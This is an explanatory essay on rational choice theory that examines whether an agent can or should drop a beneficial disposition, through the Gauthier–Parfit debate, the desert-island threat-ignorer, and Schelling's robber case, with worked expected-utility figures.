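# Can a Rational Agent Drop a Disposition at Will? Self-Modification and the Choice of a Decision Rule

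## Dispositions, decision rules and what it means to drop one at will

In the theory of rational choice, a disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way in a given kind of situation, such as a tendency to keep promises or ignore threats. Some dispositions are beneficial to have even though acting on them leaves the agent worse off. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational agent should act on such a disposition anyway when the occasion arises or try to get rid of it, if an agent can get rid of a disposition at all.

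Suppose Maria, a joiner in a small town, does well because everybody knows she keeps her word. Suppliers give her timber on credit and customers pay deposits without a contract, which is worth 8,000 dollars a year to her. In spring a merchant gave her a load of oak in return for a spoken promise to pay 3,000 dollars in the autumn. He has since sold his business and moved abroad. Nobody wrote the agreement down, and he will very probably never ask for the money. Suppose also that Maria cares only about how her own life goes, leaving aside what she owes him morally. It is now autumn, and paying would cost her 3,000 dollars and bring her almost nothing. Her disposition to keep her word has earned her a living, but acting on it now would leave her worse off. Should she try to drop it, and could she?

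The modern debate began between David Gauthier and Derek Parfit. Gauthier (1975), in *Reason and Maximization*, asked whether rational activity is the same as maximizing activity, and argued that to act rationally one must act morally, which for him meant honoring one's agreements. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued in much of his first chapter that arguments of this kind fail. He worked from the Self-interest Theory, or S, on which an act is rational if it is expectably best for the agent, meaning best when the possible results are weighted by their probabilities. On Gauthier's view, or G, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is expectably best for the agent to have. Gauthier gave his fullest case in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and the exchange continued into the 1990s. The two views are closer than they look because, as Parfit points out in *Bombs and Coconuts,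 or Rational Irrationality*, a believer in S will also want to acquire the dispositions that are expectably best to have. They disagree about whether the acts that result from those dispositions are rational.

Maria might have done better still by seeming reliable all these years without being so. Whether she could have done so depends on how well other people can read her. An agent is transparent if others can read her dispositions with certainty, and translucent if they can read them imperfectly but better than chance. Parfit illustrates the transparent case with a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other motorist stops, and the driver offers him a large reward for a ride home, to be paid when they arrive. But the driver never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He cannot lie convincingly, so the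 stranger, who would have driven a trustworthy man home, realizes he won't be paid and leaves without him.

Real people are translucent at most, and Gauthier's argument relies on the claim that they are translucent enough to make pretense a poor choice. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, notes that this premise is empirical and may fail for particular people, depending on how well they dissemble and what they lose by it, so the argument doesn't apply to a very gifted liar.

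A disposition like Maria's is narrower than a decision rule, which is an agent's general rule for choosing acts (for example, "maximize expected utility"). One person can have both, and they can lead to opposite choices about the oak. A meta-disposition is a disposition to acquire, keep or lose other dispositions under stated conditions. Parfit gives the example of a person who loses her dispositions whenever they become disastrous, and he observes that it would be good to be like this. Self-modification is any act by which an agent changes her own dispositions, preferences or decision rule, whether by moving house or by taking a drug.

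### What it means for an act to pay

Maria cannot be certain what will follow if she leaves the bill unpaid, so the claim that it pays has to be a claim about expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, where the $S_i$ are the states the world might be in:

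$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \text{ if } A)\; U(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

If a dollar counts as one unit of utility and paying counts as zero, we can calculate whether Maria does better by not paying. We assume that if she doesn't pay, there is a 5 percent chance that word gets round and costs her 20,000 dollars in lost trade. Not paying then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 3,000 + 0.05 × (3,000 − 20,000) = 2,850 − 850 = 2,000, so she does better by not paying. If the chance of discovery were above 15 percent, paying would have the higher expected utility, and there would be no puzzle because self-interest would favor honesty.

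The word "if" in the formula matters because the probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He has forgotten that studying changes the odds. There are two accounts of how the probabilities depend on the act.

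Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that one performs it. It uses the ordinary conditional probability of each state given the act, so it counts any correlation between them, whatever the source. In this sense, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads on the first toss, that is evidence that it will land heads on the next.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent evaluates an act by what it would cause. The first toss has no effect on the second, and a state that the agent cannot influence keeps the same probability whichever act she considers. The two theories agree in Maria's case because not paying would cause the risk of gossip. They disagree when an act is evidence of a good state that it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has placed money according to a forecast of the agent's choice.

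### Five questions about one disposition

There are five separate questions about Maria's disposition to keep her word: whether it is rational for her to acquire it, to have it, to retain it, to try to lose it, and to act on it. The argument that Maria benefits from being a woman of her word, so it is rational for her to pay for the oak, conflates these questions.

Acquiring a disposition is an act done at a particular time, so we can apply the formula to it as we would to any other act. When Maria was starting out, acquiring hers was clearly worthwhile. The value of a disposition includes the acts it will lead to as well as the trust it wins, so the sum already included occasional bills like this one, and 8,000 dollars a year would cover many such bills for oak.

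A disposition is a state that a person may have got from her parents without anyone choosing it. Gauthier's test, which Darwall quotes, applies to this state. By this test, a disposition is rational if someone who holds it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as she would get with any alternative. Gauthier treated talk of *choosing* one's disposition as a heuristic device. Parfit uses the word differently. He writes that, on S, the supremely rational disposition is that of someone who never does what she believes will be worse for her, but many people would be irrational to give themselves this disposition or let themselves keep it, since they would be worse off with it. So "a rational disposition" can mean one that benefits the person who has it or one that embodies the true theory of rational action, and the stranded driver's disposition was rational only in the second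 sense.

Whether Maria should keep her disposition depends on the future consequences, and especially on whether she could get it back. If the loss would be permanent and her neighbors have any ability to read her, she would be giving up $8,000 a year for a single gain of $2,000. If she could drop it for just an afternoon, dropping it would be better for her. Parfit makes the same point about promises that a person could break secretly and quickly, arguing that she would do best to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break them.

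Trying to lose the disposition is a separate act with its own expected utility. Suppose the only method costs 300 dollars and works one time in ten. If success would gain Maria 2,000 dollars, the expected utility of trying is 0.1 × 2,000 − 300, or −100. So it would be foolish for her to try, even though she would be better off this afternoon without the disposition.

The remaining question is whether it is rational to act on the disposition. According to S, paying for the oak is irrational, even if it was sensible to become the sort of person who pays. According to G, paying is rational if the disposition behind it qualifies, though Gauthier changed his mind more than once about when it has to qualify. Parfit's mildest counterexample is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, and she would be bored if it were much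 weaker. But it also drives her to work until she collapses, exhausted and depressed. Kate believes that her interests consist in her happiness, and she knows that she would be happier if she worked a little less hard. So it would be irrational for her to lose the desire, but each bout of overwork is also irrational. Parfit sees no contradiction in this, and thinks Kate can regard her lapses with some complacency because they result from a motive worth having.

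The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Parfit allows that if someone remains purely prudent when it is irrational for him to do so, it can still be rational for him to do the prudent thing, simply because that act is best for him.

Gauthier needs a principle that connects the rationality of a disposition to the rationality of the act. Darwall calls it the Inheritance Principle: if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, then so are her choices. Darwall thinks this is the real point of dispute between Gauthier and Parfit. Parfit begins with an aim, that one's life go as well as possible, and measures acts and dispositions against it separately, so he has no reason to expect the results to match. Gauthier begins with the rational person and derives rational conduct from what she is disposed to choose. Darwall objects that Gauthier then defines the rational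 person by how well she serves her own utility, which leaves him to explain why utility is the test of the disposition but not of the act. That seems hard for anyone who holds G to explain, though less hard for someone with an independent ideal of the rational person, which Darwall goes on to sketch. Superson (2005), in *The Rationality of Dispositions and the Rationality of Actions*, instead defends the view that one should judge dispositions and acts each in light of the other.

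### Four things "at will" might mean

Suppose Maria has decided that she would be better off, today, without her disposition. What might she do about it?

She might not pay. A person can act against a disposition once and still have it, as when an irritable man keeps quiet despite being annoyed. Writers on the metaphysics of dispositions speak of a mask, which *Teleological Dispositions* describes as interference that stops a disposition from showing itself. It is disputed how easily people can act against their dispositions. In Parfit's example, an imagined critic tells Kate that nobody is forcing her to work so hard. She answers that she could work less, but would do so only if she cared much less about her books. Her reply assumes that desires and dispositions determine what a person does. Parfit grants that this may be false, in which case Kate could often stop working by an act of will,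 though she would find it very hard.

Or she might cease to have the disposition just by deciding to, with no drug, training or other outside help. This is losing a disposition at will in the strict sense, and it is much stranger than breaking one promise. Parfit argues that the stranded driver cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would get him home, because he knows he will not pay when the time comes, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The same limit presumably holds for Maria. If she is sure that she will pay in the end whatever she resolves at breakfast, she can only wish that she would not pay.

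A disposition that one can drop so easily may also be one that one never had. On the simplest account, someone is disposed to pay a debt when it falls due just if they would pay it when it fell due. If Maria drops her disposition whenever a large bill arrives, she would not pay, so on this account she never had the disposition, at least for large bills. But the simple account has well-known trouble with what Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls finkish cases, in which the conditions that would test a disposition also change it. If such cases are possible, Maria may have been trustworthy until the bill came.

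Parfit thinks it hardly matters for Gauthier's purposes which description is right, because others let a person into an agreement if she appears trustworthy at the time, and someone who sincerely meant to pay could surely have appeared so. This is convincing if others can see only her present intention, but less so if they can also see that her disposition is revocable, meaning that she can drop it after acquiring it. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that a disposition everybody knows to be revocable assures nobody, and that only an irrevocable one would.

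A person can also change a disposition indirectly. Parfit lists some slow methods, such as forming habits, changing one's work or where one lives, reading certain books, and having children. Drugs and hypnosis are faster. But if the disposition rests on a belief, such as the belief that it is rational to keep one's promises, a hypnotist would have to make the person forget how she came to hold the new belief. She could not go on holding it if she remembered that she had adopted it because it was profitable. These methods are not much use to Maria. Habits take months to form and her bill is due now, and hypnosis that removed her disposition to pay for oak might well remove her disposition to pay for anything.

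Last, she might try to lose the disposition, by any method and with no guarantee of success. The claim that it is rational to try to lose a disposition is much weaker than the claim that one can lose it at will, and it is often all an argument needs. If Maria tries in earnest and fails, she still faces the bill. Parfit rejects the defense that paying must then be rational because she could not do otherwise. He argues that a person could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters, if nothing stopped her except her own desires or dispositions. The strength of a disposition may spare her some kinds of criticism, but it does not make the act rational.

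## The threat-ignorer on the island

People admire those who keep their word, which makes it easy to believe that someone who keeps it at a loss is acting rationally. But if Gauthier's view is right, it should hold for any disposition that is good for the agent to have, including those that people don't admire in this way. Parfit therefore tests it on someone who has gained a great deal by ignoring threats and now faces one that will kill her if she ignores it.

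He tells the story about "you" and "me", here called Carl and Ruth, who share a desert island. Both are transparent, and at first neither ever does what they believe will be worse for themselves. Carl then changes in one respect, becoming a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he makes Ruth his slave by regularly threatening to explode it. In *Reasons and Persons*, where the story first appeared, killing Carl would not help, because the bomb goes off unless he keeps dialing a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he has to leave Ruth's life worth living, since otherwise she would have no reason to give in.

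Ruth escapes Carl's threats by becoming a threat-ignorer, a person who ignores threats even when she knows that this will be worse for her. Carl can see that she has changed. A threat would now get him nothing and end in his own death, so he stops making them, and Ruth is free. Then, by bad luck for them both, Carl momentarily forgets that she has changed and threatens to blow them both to pieces unless she gives him a coconut. Ruth ignores him, as she is now disposed to do, and he explodes the bomb.

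Parfit gives no figures, but a few make it easier to see where the mistake lies, if there is one. Let the rest of Ruth's life be worth 100 to her if she is free, 20 if she is a slave and 0 if she dies now. Let $q$ be the chance that Carl will at some point threaten her by mistake. Then

$$EU(\text{become a threat-ignorer}) = (1-q)\times 100 + q\times 0 = 100(1-q)$$

If she stays as she is, she gets 20. So the change is better for her as long as $q$ is below 0.8, which it will be unless Carl is extremely forgetful. If $q$ is 0.05, her expected value rises from 20 to 95.

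Once Carl has demanded the coconut, $q$ no longer matters. Ruth gets 0 if she ignores him and 20 if she hands over the coconut, assuming that Carl notices she has given in and resumes his earlier behavior. Parfit concludes that it was rational for Ruth to become a threat-ignorer but that it is irrational for her to ignore this threat. Gauthier cannot easily accept both claims, because on his view an act is rational if it follows from a rational disposition.

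### Three versions of Gauthier's view

Ruth's disposition benefited her greatly last month but is about to get her killed. Anyone who judges acts by the value of the disposition behind them must therefore specify when that value counts and over what stretch of her life. Parfit sets out three principles that Gauthier held or could hold, and matches them to what Gauthier calls levels of commitment.

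According to (A), Gauthier's third and strongest level, it is rational for someone to act on a disposition if she acquired it because she reasonably believed that acquiring it would make her life go better. Ruth reasonably expected 95 instead of 20, so (A) implies that it is rational for her to ignore Carl's threat and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. In *Morals by Agreement*, he wrote, "We are unmoved."

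Gauthier later retreated to (B), his second level. According to (B), it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better. Having once had reason to expect this isn't enough. Gauthier said that a person may drop a disposition once she knows that it has failed to improve her life. When Carl makes his threat, Ruth learns that her change will have taken her from 20 to 0, so (B) no longer implies that it is rational for her to ignore him.

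Parfit then supposes Ruth knows that, if she had not become a threat-ignorer, she would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying an order that turned out to be fatal. If the months of freedom she has had since then were worth 5, she is 5 better off than if she had never changed, even if Carl kills her now, and by (B) it is again rational to refuse him the coconut. Parfit cannot see why she should remain a threat-ignorer, and die as a result, merely because this once saved her life. He grants that loyalty to a disposition makes some sense with promises, since we may feel that someone who has gained from being trustworthy should stay so when it becomes a burden. He thinks it makes little sense with threats. He begins with "So what?" in replying to Gauthier's claim that a person whose threat has failed has a reason to carry it out, because the expected value of her policy depended on her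 willingness to do so.

To give Ruth more to lose than a life of slavery, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If she hands over the coconut, she will soon be free, which is worth about 99 after subtracting 1 for the coconut. (B) still gives the same answer, because it compares the 5 that Ruth has gained by becoming a threat-ignorer with the 0 she would otherwise have had, and leaves out the 99 she could still have.

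Gauthier could answer this version with (C), under which it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it now makes one's life go better. Once the threat has been made and the boat is on the beach, having the disposition is a disaster, so (C) does not support acting on it. Parfit offers (C) as one interpretation of Gauthier's first and weakest level, at which a person acts on a costly disposition only as long as she expects adherence to it to be best from then on. Gauthier might have meant adherence now and for the rest of her life, but Parfit reads it as adherence now, because on the longer reading the principle would not cover dispositions that are worth acquiring and then losing.

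Each principle gives a sufficient condition for an act to be rational. When an act doesn't meet the condition, the principle doesn't determine whether it is rational, so Gauthier can agree that Ruth should give in.

| Version of the case | (A), third level | (B), second level | (C), first level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl makes the fatal threat | Rational to ignore it | Silent | Silent |
| The disposition also once saved Ruth's life | Rational to ignore it | Rational to ignore it | Silent |
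| A rescue party has landed as well | Rational to ignore it | Rational to ignore it | Silent |

The original story therefore counts only against (A). Parfit needs Ruth's earlier escape from death to create a problem for (B), and he needs the boat to make that problem hard to accept.

### What (C) would cost

If (C) handles every version of the story, Gauthier could simply adopt it. He seems to have done so at one point, when he discussed a man who takes a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats. But he was mainly interested in promises, where (C) gives him much less than he needs.

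In defending promise-keeping, Gauthier compared only permanent dispositions and thought it enough that trustworthy people do better on the whole. Parfit points out that, to use (C), Gauthier would have to show that being trustworthy is good for a person at the time she keeps her word. His argument shows at most that it is good for her while she is making the agreement. Maria, the joiner who owes 3,000 dollars for oak, would expect to be 2,000 dollars better off if she could lose her trustworthiness for just this afternoon. So (C) does not show that she should pay. It even implies that she would be rational to act on the disposition that would be best for her this afternoon, which is the disposition not to pay.

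In some cases (C) may still support paying. Suppose that on the day the oak bill falls due, Maria is bargaining with another merchant over a load of ash, and he is good at telling whether she is trustworthy. Her trustworthiness then still benefits her. Parfit accepts this, but many promises fall due when nobody is watching and no other deal is in progress.

Gauthier could try to close the gap by claiming that people are so translucent that nobody can ever count on breaking a promise in secret. Parfit replies that this would give up what was new in Gauthier's theory and return to the ancient claim that honesty is always the best policy. Gauthier later dropped the claim that we cannot deceive others, and suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh what we lose by keeping promises we could have got away with breaking. Parfit asks what these benefits are, if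 insincerity would go undetected. Peace of mind and a good conscience are possible answers, but Parfit thinks they are not enough for Gauthier's purposes.

By contrast, Gauthier gives up almost nothing if he retreats from (A) to (B). He only has to add the condition that people don't know that the constraints of morality have been bad for them on the whole, and Parfit thinks most of the constraints would meet it. So Gauthier has good reason to stop at (B), and Parfit needs an argument that will move him from it.

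### Losing the disposition on Gauthier's terms

Ruth would gain 99 by ceasing to be a threat-ignorer, but Parfit sees that he would beg the question if he concluded from this alone that it is rational for her to try. That would judge her attempt by its expected results, as the Self-interest Theory does, and Gauthier rejects that theory. So in a note to the essay, Parfit looks for a way to reach the same conclusion from Gauthier's premises.

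Suppose that Ruth loses her dispositions whenever they become disastrous. This is a higher-level disposition, and it would be in her interests to have it. According to Gauthier, it is rational to act on a disposition that is in one's interests. Ruth's disposition to ignore threats has just become disastrous, so on his theory it is now rational for her to try to lose it. This argument does not rely on the claim that her attempt is rational because it will have good effects.

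If Ruth could stop being a threat-ignorer by trying, it is irrational for her to remain one. Gauthier might accept this and still maintain (B), saying that although Ruth shouldn't have kept the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it as long as she has it. Parfit allows that a man can be irrational to stay prudent and still rational to act prudently, but that man's act is rational because it is good for him. Refusing Carl the coconut is good for nobody, so only the disposition behind the refusal could make it rational. If Ruth is irrational to keep that disposition, it can hardly justify the refusal.

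Suppose instead that Ruth could not lose the disposition however hard she tried. Gauthier might say that keeping it is then not irrational, since it isn't something she does. Parfit answers that it would be irrational for her to keep it if she could lose it, and that this "seems enough" to undermine the claim that she must be rational in acting on it. He argues this more briefly and words it cautiously, but the point is fair. Ruth's inability to lose the disposition adds nothing in its favor, just as a prisoner's inability to leave his cell gives him no good reason to want to be in it.

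Gauthier could also apply the point about inability to the act itself. We normally think that if somebody ought to do something, she can do it. If Ruth's disposition is so strong that she cannot bring herself to hand over the coconut, then it cannot be rational for her to hand it over, and so, the reply goes, it is rational for her to refuse. Gauthier may make this move in *Morals by Agreement*, where he considers Hume's "sensible knave", who keeps the general rule of honesty but takes advantage of all the exceptions. Gauthier says that a person with the right disposition is not able to take advantage of them.

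Parfit argues that if Ruth had overcome her disposition and survived until the rescuers reached her, Gauthier would have to agree that she had acted rationally, so her failure to overcome it cannot make the opposite act rational. As with Maria, Ruth's own dispositions do not count as preventing her from acting differently. The "can" that goes with "ought" has to be compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. Otherwise, if determinism were true, nobody could ever have acted differently and we would have to call every act rational. Besides, Gauthier gave up this defense when he gave up (A). He then agreed that a person can have acquired a disposition rationally, be unable to overcome it, and still not be rational in acting on it.

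### If Carl can read the meta-disposition too

Parfit doesn't ask in this essay what would happen if Carl could also read Ruth's meta-disposition. Carl ought to be able to, since both of them are transparent, and if he can, the argument has a problem.

Ruth is disposed to ignore threats, but also to lose that disposition when it becomes disastrous. It becomes disastrous as soon as Carl makes a threat that he will carry out, because ignoring him then yields 0 and obeying him yields 20. Carl is a threat-fulfiller, so he always carries out his threats. The first threat he makes on purpose therefore removes the disposition, and Ruth obeys. Carl can foresee this, so he has no reason to stop threatening her, and she remains a slave. Her disposition could protect her only if she would still ignore Carl when doing so was disastrous.

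Suppose Ruth is planning her escape and considers whether to have the meta-disposition. She can expect 95 without it and 20 with it, so at that time it is plainly not in her interests, and the premise of Parfit's argument is false. MacIntosh objects that a revocable disposition reassures nobody. Similarly, a disposition deters nobody if everyone knows it will vanish under pressure.

Parfit grants something very like this in another note, where he considers the objection that Ruth's disposition was too crude, and that she should have become disposed to ignore threats *except* when doing so would be disastrous. He accepts Gauthier's answer that any such qualification might have made the disposition less valuable at the outset, and he stipulates that only the unqualified disposition would in fact have been as good for her. But a disposition to ignore threats that vanishes when ignoring them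 would be disastrous leads to the same acts on the same occasions as a disposition with that exception, and Carl cares only about the acts. So if the exception would have made Ruth's disposition less valuable, the meta-disposition would have done so too.

Parfit has another reason for rejecting the exception. If threat-ignoring could have an escape clause, so could trustworthiness, and a person might then count as trustworthy while breaking any promise that had become too burdensome, which would defeat Gauthier's argument. The meta-disposition would defeat it too, since someone who loses her trustworthiness whenever it becomes too burdensome will break the same promises.

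The two notes can be reconciled if they concern different dates. When Parfit says that the meta-disposition would be in Ruth's interests, she is already facing the threat and the boat is on the beach. Deterrence is over, so Carl's ability to read her no longer matters. A meta-disposition acquired now would be worth 99 and have no drawback for her. It would even satisfy (A) and (B), since she would acquire it because she reasonably expected it to improve her life, and it would do so. But the stipulation about the unqualified disposition concerns the day when she made her escape. She could have been right to want no escape clause that day even if she is right to want one now.

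But this proves more than Parfit needs. If a meta-disposition counts even when someone acquires it in the middle of a threat, (B) will never bind anyone. Whenever an old disposition required an act that was bad for the agent, the agent could acquire a new disposition to drop the old one, and (B) would permit that too. Gauthier would presumably answer that Ruth should be the kind of person who does not reconsider, because Carl has nothing to fear from someone who does.

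MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, takes the dispute to this level for threats to retaliate. He starts from Mark Vorobej's argument that it is best to have a retaliatory disposition before an attack and a non-retaliatory one afterwards, so by Gauthier's own standard retaliation is irrational once the attack has come. Gauthier answers that the agent already allowed for the chance of failure when she first chose, so calculating again would count it twice. MacIntosh disagrees, because the threat might still have worked when she first chose and now it cannot, so the second calculation uses different facts. Gauthier can say that it is best to be someone who stands by her old dispositions, but MacIntosh replies that after the attack it is best to be someone who chooses again. One could keep adding levels, and at each of them the agent would do best to be bound before the attack and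 free to choose again after it.

So the meta-disposition refutes Gauthier only if we should assess it at the time of the threat, which is what he and Parfit already disagree about.

There is a case for the earlier date. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, argues that it is "perverse" to say that the best policy for a situation becomes wrong when the situation arises and nothing else has changed. Dean is defending cooperation, but the argument also applies here. Ruth allowed for a 5 percent chance that Carl would slip, and now he has. She has learned how the gamble came out, but she hasn't found any error in her reasoning. This is a good defense of her decision to gamble, though it is less clear that it defends refusing to cut her losses when she still can.

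Dean also allows that changes in the world can alter which policy is right, and the arrival of the boat looks like such a change, unless Ruth had already taken it into account. The boat also makes possible a narrower meta-disposition, which Carl could read without much harm to her. Suppose that from the start Ruth is disposed to stop ignoring threats once rescuers have landed. Until then, Carl gains nothing by threatening her. On the last day he may deliberately demand a coconut, and she will hand it over and leave with 99. Without this meta-disposition, she would leave with 100 unless Carl threatened her by mistake that day, in which case she would die. If the chance of that mistake is $p$, she can expect $100(1-p)$, which is less than 99 whenever $p$ is above 0.01. Above that threshold, the narrower meta-disposition is worth having from the beginning, provided that Carl cannot extort much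 more than a coconut in the time left. Parfit could use it to keep his conclusion about the rescue without relying on a rule for all disastrous dispositions, but he would have to withdraw the stipulation that only the unqualified disposition would have been as good.

### Gauthier's defense and his later retreat

Gauthier set out his levels of commitment in "Rationality and the Rational Aim", his contribution to *Reading Parfit* (1997), a collection of critical essays on Parfit's work. He holds that a disposition is rational if having it will make one's life go at least as well as having any other humanly possible disposition. His chief objection to the Self-interest Theory is that, if it were true, being rational could be a curse. Ruth's slavery is an example. As long as she acts as the theory requires, Carl can exploit her, and under the theory she can become free only by becoming someone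 who will act irrationally. On Gauthier's view, she can be both free and fully rational.

Parfit does not think this counts against the Self-interest Theory, because irrationality sometimes pays and any good theory should admit it. He also finds the phrase "humanly possible" awkward for Gauthier, who says elsewhere that which disposition is rational may depend on a person's circumstances. These surely include what is possible for that person. If the standard is instead what some human being could manage, trustworthiness fails, because a skilled deceiver who only seems trustworthy does better. Ruth's disposition would also fail, since it would be better to look like a threat-ignorer but be ready to give in.

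Merricks (1999), in *Review of Dancy*, reports that this essay and the others in the collection were complete five or six years before the book came out. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) is therefore the later statement of his view, and he concedes more in it.

His example there is a lane that serves two farms. The farmer at the far end proposes to stop helping with the upkeep, reasoning that his neighbor needs most of the lane herself and will have to maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it go to ruin, but he stops helping. If she now carries out her threat, she will have no usable lane, which is worse for her than maintaining it alone, as she would have done if she had never threatened him. Gauthier used to say that she should carry out the threat if making it had been a good bet. He now thinks that this ignores something she has learned. However reasonable the threat was, its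 failure shows that making it was not to her advantage. Promises are usually different. When someone helps with my harvest because I promised to help with his, I have got what I wanted from the promise and learned nothing that counts against making it.

On Gauthier's new account, honoring a commitment is rational only if one expects to do better by honoring it than if one had made no commitment at all. This would rule out carrying out almost any failed threat, so he extends the comparison to whole policies. If a firm always retaliates when competitors cut prices, it may lose money by retaliating this time, but retaliating is still rational if the firm is better off than if it had never had the policy. But Gauthier holds that no policy can rationally require an "apocalyptic" act, one that would do the agent more harm than all the good the policy has brought or can be expected to bring. He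 adds that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats.

Gauthier does not apply this to the island, and Parfit, who finished his essay in 1994, says he has not tried to take Gauthier's most recent work into account. But it is not hard to apply. In the original story, if Ruth ignores Carl's threat, she loses everything she could have hoped to gain by resisting threats, so it is not rational for her to ignore it. If resisting threats once saved her life, however, then even after the explosion she is 5 better off than she would have been without the policy. She therefore passes Gauthier's test, and it is again rational for her to refuse the coconut while the rescuers come up the beach. Parfit's additions are as much of a problem for this account as they are for (B).

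Another consequence of the account is perhaps more damaging. On the first day of her new life, Ruth has not yet gained anything from resisting threats. If Carl threatened her that day, refusing would leave her with 0, whereas she would have had 20 with no policy, so it would be rational for her to give in. Carl can see this, so he keeps threatening her, and Ruth stays a slave. Gauthier accepts results of this kind. He concedes that a sincere apocalyptic threat might save a person from serious misfortune and that a rational person still could not make it. So being rational can be a misfortune on his view too, which removes much of his complaint against the Self-interest Theory.

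### Tom, Joe and the accidental threat

A later retelling, posted online, moves the story to an ordinary neighborhood. Tom fulfills his threats whatever the cost to himself, and others can see this about him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbor Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Afterwards Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats, and this is just as visible to others. The next day Tom sees the change and leaves him alone. Later, an unexpected mental glitch leads Tom to threaten Joe again. Joe ignores him and both of them die. The retelling has the same moral as Parfit's story, that it can be good to have a disposition even when it is not a good idea to act on it. Many of the people who discussed the retelling started from the opposite view, that one should act on the dispositions one would wish to have.

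One of them replied that Joe took the wrong pill and should have become disposed to ignore all threats except those that are transparently the result of a glitch. Giving in to such a threat does not encourage others, because nobody decides to have a glitch. With Ruth's numbers, an exception for accidental threats raises the value of her disposition from $100(1-q)$ to $100(1-q)+20q$, or from 95 to 96 when $q$ is 0.05. Unlike an exception for disastrous threats, it does not depend on how much she stands to lose, so Carl can read it and still have no reason to threaten her. But Ruth must be able to tell accidental threats from deliberate ones, or Carl will learn to make his deliberate threats look accidental.

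This improves on the disposition in the story, but it does not refute Parfit. He stipulates that no other disposition would have served Ruth as well as the unqualified one, and then asks what she should do. The reply does show how much the example depends on that stipulation, since an agent who could fine-tune her dispositions would seldom end up in Ruth's position.

Others objected to separating disposition from act. They argued that people act only from the dispositions they have, so if Joe would give in when Tom actually threatened him, he was never a threat-ignorer, and Tom would have seen that. It then makes no sense to recommend that Joe both have the disposition and give in. On their view, we should evaluate his total disposition, meaning everything about him that settles what he would do.

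The writer who retold the story replied that people also have dispositions in a coarser sense. Tom might know everything about Joe's beliefs and desires without knowing the exact state of his brain. Joe could then be a threat-ignorer in that he would almost always ignore threats, yet on one occasion have an unforeseeable change of heart and save both their lives. It would be odd to call this choice irrational. A critic doubted whether a choice that came from a random glitch in Joe's brain would be his at all.

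The objectors are right that Joe cannot plan to get both benefits. If he meant to give in when it mattered, someone good enough at reading him would notice. But it doesn't follow that his refusal is rational. Another participant compared him to people whose fixed aversion to losses leads them to turn down bets that are clearly in their favor. They cannot both have that disposition and take the bets, but if this excused them, no settled habit of bad choice could be criticized. Parfit likewise says that Ruth's inability to overcome her disposition cannot make her refusal rational.

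Readers who still disagree may have different intuitions about what "rational" means, and more examples may not help. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, which defends a corrected form of Gauthier's approach, concedes that intuitions give no strong reason to prefer it to causal decision theory. It proposes asking instead which theory better serves the purposes for which people commonly use the notion of rationality. Dean suggests a different comparison. Gauthier's constrained maximizers face awkward cases only when somebody misjudges somebody else, whereas straightforward maximizers do badly even when everyone can read everyone else perfectly. Carl's lapse fits the first claim, since Ruth would have been safe if he had remembered that she ignored threats. The second helps Gauthier less on the island, because a believer in the Self-interest Theory in Ruth's position would also have turned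 herself into a threat-ignorer if she could, and the same lapse would have killed her.

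## The robber and the drug that makes its taker irrational

Ruth's disposition outlasted her need for it, so much of the dispute was about whether she should have dropped it. In another of Parfit's examples, the agent doesn't have to drop his disposition, because it comes from a drug. It helps him while he is in danger and then wears off. Parfit calls the example Schelling's Case, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*.

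A robber breaks into a house whose owner, call him Walter, keeps gold in a safe. Walter has phoned the police, but they are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber tells him to open the safe within five minutes or he will start shooting Walter's children, one by one. If Walter gives him the gold, the family will be able to describe his car to the police, so he may well kill them all before he drives off. If Walter refuses, the robber may shoot one child to prove that he means it. But Walter has a drug at hand that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling about the room, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats and torture can no longer make Walter open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill him,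 since Walter no longer seems likely to note down his license plate, so the robber flees.

We can put some invented numbers on this. Let the rest of Walter's life be worth 100 to him if he keeps his family and property, and 0 if the robber kills them all. Suppose that handing over the gold would cost him 5 and leave a 60 percent chance of being killed, and that refusing while sane would be no better. The drug cuts the chance to 10 percent, but Walter can expect to do damage worth 8 while he is mad. Then

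$$EU(\text{hand over the gold}) = 0.4 \times 95 = 38$$

$$EU(\text{take the drug}) = 0.9 \times (100-8) = 82.8$$

Parfit thinks that on any plausible theory, Walter should take the drug. He calls this rational irrationality, meaning that it is rational for Walter to make himself irrational, though what he then does is irrational. Parfit uses the case to argue that acting on a motive can be irrational even when it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to get rid of it. While the robber is in the house, Walter would be foolish to end his madness even if he could, but his behavior is still mad.

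Walter also cannot avoid acting irrationally at some point that evening. It would be irrational not to take the drug, but if he takes it, his later acts will be irrational. One might object that no theory can demand the impossible. Parfit replies that every acceptable theory implies that Walter cannot avoid acting irrationally, so this implication cannot count against the Self-interest Theory in particular.

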